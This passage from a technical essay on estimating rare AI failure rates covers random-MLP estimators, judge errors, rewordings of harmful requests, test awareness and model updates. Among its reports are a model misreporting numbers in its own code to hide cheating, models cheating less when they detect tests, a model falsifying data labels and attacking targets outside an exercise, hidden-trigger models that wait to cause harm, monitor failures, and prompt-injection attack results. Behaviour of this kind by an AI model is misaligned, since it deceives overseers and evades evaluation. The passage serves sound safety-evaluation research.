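The strongest evidence so far comes from *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights when its inputs are independent standard normal variables. (This is Wilson Wu. The Wu of Wu and Hilton is Gabriel Wu.)

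For a single ReLU neuron with a standard normal input, calculus gives the exact average output, 1/√(2π) or about 0.40, whereas an estimate from 100 random inputs would have an error of about 15%. For a whole network, the method summarizes the activations by their *cumulants* and passes these from layer to layer. Cumulants are the means, the covariances, and higher-order terms that measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The method keeps terms up to some order K and drops most of the rest.

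Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks with a fixed number of layers and a width of n neurons, their best version reaches a squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², while direct sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions and high accuracy (ε² no larger than about 1/n²). In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the method needed about 1,000 times less computation than direct sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight layers, it began to do worse than sampling at K = 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

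Wu and colleagues also tested rare events by estimating how often a neuron in the last hidden layer of a four-layer network exceeds a threshold of 3. With as much computation as 5,695 direct samples, the relative error was under 30% for events with a probability of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. Direct sampling would need about 6.3 million samples for that accuracy, or roughly 1,100 times as much computation. The method outperformed direct sampling and three other baselines for probabilities down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. There is no training computation to add, but the networks were untrained and the event was a smooth threshold with no hidden trigger.

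ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* also applies the approach to three other random problems: estimating the probability that a random point satisfies many random linear inequalities, the number of solutions to random logic formulas, and the permanent of a random matrix (a relative of the determinant). The algorithms roughly match sampling on the first two problems and do worse on the third.

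These methods remain weak on deep networks. ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd organized a White-Box Estimation Challenge in 2026, and its first phase used random networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, according to the blogger jamesrahenry. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that scored 4.2 times better than direct sampling. But the entry ran every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs, which improves on random sampling without analyzing the weights.

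The larger gap is that the method does not yet cover trained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the algorithm tracks the lowest-order departures from a normal distribution, while training can make particular higher-order departures much more important. The algorithm's description would have to identify these departures and be updated at every training step. ARC's leading idea is to treat the trained weights as a random draw from some more structured distribution, though it doubts that this will work exactly as stated.

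Summarizing one layer at a time also loses information about how the network computed its values. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes it again in the next layer, and checks that the two answers agree. The answers always agree, but a summary that treats the first one as an unrelated coin toss gives a 50% chance of agreement.

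### Whether good estimates are possible at all

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that low-probability estimation can work. ARC has publicized his posts about obstacles to the programme. He considers the probability that a chatbot, given ten random dictionary words as a prompt, writes at least 100 words that end in one particular threat. An enormous number of unrelated stories could lead to that threat, and he sees no way to add up their probabilities reliably. If the chatbot can search the web, the answer also depends on what it finds there.

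Some of the information needed for an estimate may not be in the network. Suppose a model fails only on prompts with three unusual properties, each of which appears in two prompts out of 10,000. If the properties are independent, the failure probability is 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always appear together, it is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher. The correct figure depends on how often the properties occur together in the prompts people write, and analyzing the weights can't reveal that unless the model has learned it.

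The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replies that an estimate only has to reflect as much as the model or its training process "knows". ARC is mainly concerned about a model that deliberately waits for a chance to cause harm, and it argues that such a model would fail far more often than a harmless one, so even a rough estimate would separate the two. After a year at ARC, Matolcsi still found it unclear what it means to know as much as the training process. If it means extracting the model's belief about when its chance will come, that is a different problem, and tracking distributions through the layers may not help with it.

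This reply also limits what the estimates can be used for. An estimate that reflects only what the model has learned could expose a deliberate strategy, but an operator could not use it to predict the number of failures next month. Matolcsi accepts that an inaccurate estimate might still be useful in training, as a number to minimize.

Another objection is that testers cannot produce some triggers. For example, a model could behave well until it sees the prime factors of a particular number that is too large for anyone to factor yet. Any distribution that testers can sample from would give those factors a negligible probability. Hilton replies that testers could define the distribution by a condition, such as "inputs that pass this check", even if they cannot generate an example. An estimator that works from the model's structure might be able to use such a definition, but nobody has built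 one that does.

Accurately estimating a network's failure probability is also *NP-hard* in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proof uses *3-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. A network can encode such a list and fail only when its input is a solution. Its failure probability is then above zero only if a solution exists, so an accurate estimate would also solve the 3-SAT problem.

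A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that 3-SAT takes exponential time. It was an open conjecture until October 2026, when OpenAI refuted it with a machine-checked proof. Lance Fortnow described the result that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. ARC's discussion of the barrier doesn't rely on the hypothesis. NP-hardness is unaffected, and P versus NP is still open, but the hypothesis can no longer support the claim that the time must grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

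The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts the barrier but argues that it concerns the worst case. If someone picks 100 conditions at random, each on three different variables, a random assignment satisfies each condition with probability 7/8. The expected share of assignments that satisfy all 100 is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is a sensible estimate even if nobody can tell whether this particular list has a solution. If training has selected a list that does have solutions, the estimate will be badly wrong, but the information that guided the selection was available during training. ARC hopes to collect that information as training proceeds, but has not yet demonstrated that it can.

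For now, these estimates depend on the assumption that the terms the algorithm drops are small. Wu and colleagues have proved this on average for wide random networks, under the conditions of their theorem. An evaluator could check the estimates on a trained network by starting with a threshold that the network often exceeds and comparing the estimate with direct sampling. The evaluator could then raise the threshold, switching to importance sampling as the event gets rarer. A harder test would use a trigger trained into the network.

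## When the judge, the inputs or the model change

Every method described so far estimates p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] for one judge C, one model M and one distribution D of inputs. If the judge makes mistakes, users send inputs from a different distribution, or the developer replaces the model, even the exact value of p can be far from the system's failure rate in use, and drawing more samples does not reduce this difference.

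### False alarms from the judge

Suppose a model fails on one response in 100,000, and the judge catches every failure but also flags one harmless response in 1,000. A million responses then contain 10 failures and produce about 1,000 false alarms. About 99% of the flags are wrong, and the estimated failure rate is about 101 times the true rate. To limit false alarms to a tenth of the real failures, the judge could flag at most about one harmless response in a million.

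An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. If the judge has recall τ and flags a share φ of harmless responses, it flags a share q = τp + φ(1 − p) of all responses, so

p = (q − φ)/(τ − φ).

In the example, an accuracy of 10% requires knowing φ to within 10⁻⁶, a thousandth of its value. Measuring φ that precisely would take about a million false alarms, and people would have to check a billion harmless responses to find them. Checking only the flagged responses takes much less work. Ten million responses produce about 10,000 flags, which include 100 real failures, enough for a relative error of 10%. Checking the flags doesn't find failures that the judge missed.

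Importance sampling can make the problem harder to see. The perfect proposal for this judge produces only flagged responses, in their original proportions, so 99% of what it produces is harmless. The weights are all equal, so the estimate has zero variance, yet it is still 101 times too high. A trained proposal may do even worse. Training favors whatever raises the chance of a flag, so if false alarms are easier to produce than failures, the proposal may produce almost nothing else. Using a more careful judge to define the event, and the first judge only to guide training, keeps the first judge's false alarms from biasing the estimate. Iterative Unalignment uses its surrogate in this way.

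For the rarest events, every flag a monitor raises may be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that grades the behavior of Codex, the company's coding agent, from 0 to 4, where 4 is for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. Outside synthetic tests of the monitor, every grade of 4 so far has been a false positive.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming through attempts by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that a grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanations made the flags look like bugs in the grader, but closer inspection showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code.

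A judge's recall can also differ between models, which makes comparisons unreliable. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor raised 73 flags of severity 3 or higher for Sol and 34 for Astra, a drop of 53%. The monitor judged the models by their written reasoning, and in other tests Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehavior but only 37% of Astra's, these counts would be consistent with no improvement. OpenAI's other alignment tests do suggest a real improvement, but the flag counts alone can't show how large it is.

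### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues tested how much a failure probability depends on wording. They had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests, without any attempt at a jailbreak. (Grok-3 refused to reword the other four requests.) They then estimated the failure probability of each rewording with importance sampling. Results for two of the requests were:

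| Subject of the request | Target model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

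The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the researchers checked the worst rewordings by direct sampling. For a subset of 100 requests, they drew 100 new responses to each wording. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the worst rewordings. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

A single wording can account for most of the average failure probability. For Phi-4 and the request about xenophobia, the average over all 26 wordings is at least 0.7%, even if 24 of the 25 rewordings never produce a failure. That is nearly 8,000 times the probability for the original wording. To estimate how often a kind of request leads to harm, an evaluator therefore has to include the variation in wording in the reference distribution.

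Angell and colleagues also used these estimates to forecast the highest failure probability among n new prompts. If F(τ) is the share of evaluated prompts with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They fitted F to an evaluation set containing a random 30% of the rewordings, and the forecasts matched the other 70% well. But a random split puts seven or eight rewordings of a typical request in the evaluation set, so nearly every "new" prompt was a variant of one they had already measured. The formula also assumes that prompts arrive independently, and it gives zero chance that a new prompt will exceed the highest failure probability in the evaluation set.

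### People who search for failures

Let D′ be the distribution of inputs that people send in practice, and let R be the largest value of D′(x)/D(x) over all inputs. The failure rate in use is then at most R × p. If no input becomes more than ten times as common, the failure rate can't rise more than tenfold. But someone looking for failures may send an input that has probability 10⁻¹² under D. R can then be as high as 10¹², so even if p is one in a billion, the bound is 1,000, which is useless because a failure rate can't exceed 1.

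An attacker can also keep trying. OpenAI reports a test by the company Gray Swan that used 1,810 attacks, which hide instructions in material an agent reads. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over scenarios, was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. If every scenario were equally difficult and attempts were independent, 8.5% would mean about 0.6% per attempt and 45% after 100 attempts. But if 8.5% of scenarios always led to a failure and the rest never did, the chance after 100 attempts would still be 8.5%.

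For multi-turn jailbreaks, OpenAI reports results by the number of attempts the attacker gets. The model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This measures resistance to the particular attackers tested, and a new attacker may do better.

### Borrowing inputs from real traffic

Recent conversations are a natural source of inputs that represent ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations between users and an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. The forecast for the new model is the share of these responses that a grader flags. This is direct sampling with recent traffic as the reference distribution. They analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds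 of misbehavior.

Across 60 combinations of release and misbehavior, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the rates after release, on a logarithmic scale. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's older evaluations, which used prompts that had caused misbehavior before, were correct in 7 of them. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

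The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own deployment. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Importance sampling would only have estimated the same wrong rate with fewer samples.

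Plain simulation also has trouble with very rare events. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest selecting stored conversations that are more likely to cause failures, then weighting the results to correct for the selection. The weights depend only on how likely the evaluator was to select each conversation, so the method doesn't need a formula for the probability of the conversation itself. But it can't find failures on prompts missing from the records.

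Outside evaluators usually can't access such records. Estimates based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were typically off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent OpenAI traffic.

### Models that recognize tests

Some models behave differently when they detect a test, but this doesn't bias a correctly weighted estimate, even if the proposal produces strange prompts. A network with fixed weights has the same output distribution for the same input, whoever sends it, as long as the input includes everything available to the model, such as the system prompt, the tools and the dates on files. If the model treats a garbled prompt as a test and behaves well, it would behave just as well if a user sent that prompt. The importance weight makes the prompt count only as much as it does under the reference distribution. Strange prompts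 may still waste samples and raise the variance.

A reference distribution whose tasks look like tests is a much more serious problem. Suppose a model fails on one in 10,000 real tasks but on only one in a million tasks that it classifies as tests. If it classifies 90% of the reference tasks as tests, p is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Even a perfect estimate of p would then be only about one-ninth of the real failure rate.

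Adding one sentence to a prompt can greatly change how often a model cheats. peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. When a line at the start of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark, the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings tentative, and this comparison used only one environment.

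Many standard evaluations are easy to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from evaluations, it answered yes for 98.9% to 100% of those from each kind of traditional evaluation and 5.38% of those from real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so they also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while doing the tasks. They found mentions of an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment evaluations and in 0.018% of real conversations. On all their measures, simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic.

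Newer models may be harder to test even in this way. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. But this exclusion works only if the model writes down what it has noticed, and Anthropic describes evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model as "not always verbalized". In the extreme case where Astra would have seriously misbehaved on all the tasks it recognized as tests had it believed they were real, its true rate would be about 9.6%, roughly 150 times the measured 0.063%.

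Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage, and found that it expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at very high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. In one test, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. The sampling error is about 24% of that rate, but Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because of the test awareness and the short testing period.

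cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measurement based on a model's internal activity. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means that the internal evidence connects the awareness to a specific choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behavior, or in which direction.

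A model that suspects it is in a simulation may be careful in case someone is grading it, or reckless because nothing real is at stake, so a test could underestimate or overestimate the risk. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, where it attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this influenced its actions. If the model attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, the test overestimates the risk.

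### Trials that depend on each other

The relative error formula and the 3/n limit assume independent trials with the same failure probability, but that probability can change over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehavior varied more within a deployment than from one deployment to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this.

Memory can make failures occur in clusters. Suppose an agent handles tasks in groups of 100 that share a memory, and one bad entry makes the whole group fail. Then 10,000 tasks without a failure amount to only 100 independent trials, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.03%. Clustering also changes how failures are spread over time. At a million tasks a day and a failure rate of one in a million, independent failures would affect 63% of days. Failures in groups of 100 would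 affect only about 1% of days, but there would be 100 failures on each of those days.

An evaluator also has to specify what counts as one trial, such as a message or a conversation. If one message in 100,000 is a failure and every conversation has 50 messages, the share of conversations with a failure can range from one in 100,000, if all the messages in a bad conversation fail, to one in 2,000, if no conversation has more than one failure.

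In a long conversation, the user's next message depends on the model's last answer. Angell and colleagues propose, but have not tested, simulating the user with another model. The importance weight is then the product of the target model's probabilities for its own turns, divided by the same product under the proposal. The user's turns cancel because the same simulated user replies in both cases, so the weights can't correct for an unrealistic simulated user. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, but rarer failures may depend more on a long exchange.

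Agents add another problem because their actions can have lasting effects. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, screens its customer-service agents in simulation. In the simulation, tools that would change an account return made-up responses, so it doesn't test persistent state or side effects.

### What to re-estimate after an update

Failure rates can change a lot from one model version to the next. Williams and colleagues measured extremist content at 0.1 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5, 2.0 for GPT-5.1, 0.8 for GPT-5.2 and 4.6 for GPT-5.4. A system's failure rate can also change when its weights don't. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Each product needs its own estimate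 for failures that those safeguards affect.

If the prompt is fixed and the responses are random, stored responses can be reused after the model is updated. A response x drawn from proposal g gets the new weight f_new(x)/g(x), where f_new(x) is the probability that the updated model produces x. Computing this weight takes one pass of the new model, and the judge's verdict on the text stays the same. But the evaluator trained g on the old model, so g may hardly ever produce a kind of failure that the update introduced.

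| What changed | What the evaluator can reuse | What the evaluator has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights or system prompt, with random responses | Stored responses and verdicts, with new weights | The search for new kinds of failure, and the judge's error rates |
| Model weights or system prompt, with random inputs | Stored inputs and their importance weights | Every run of the model, every verdict, and the search for new failures |
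| Filter on the model's outputs | Stored responses and their importance weights | The filter's decisions, and the search for failures that get past it |
| Judge | Stored responses and their importance weights | Verdicts, and the proposal if the new event is broader |
| Traffic | Measured failure rates for stored prompts | The share of each kind of prompt, and tests of new kinds |

Splitting and control variates take more work to update. Splitting has to start again after a change to the model, because its samples came from the old model. A control variate needs a new coefficient, and the detector's average must also be recomputed if the detector reads the model's responses.

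After release, an evaluator can check the estimate against real traffic, but this may take longer than the model stays in service. Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a relative error of 10% takes ten million conversations, or 100 days of traffic for a service with 100,000 conversations a day. For comparison, Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 ten weeks after it published the system card for Fable 5.1.
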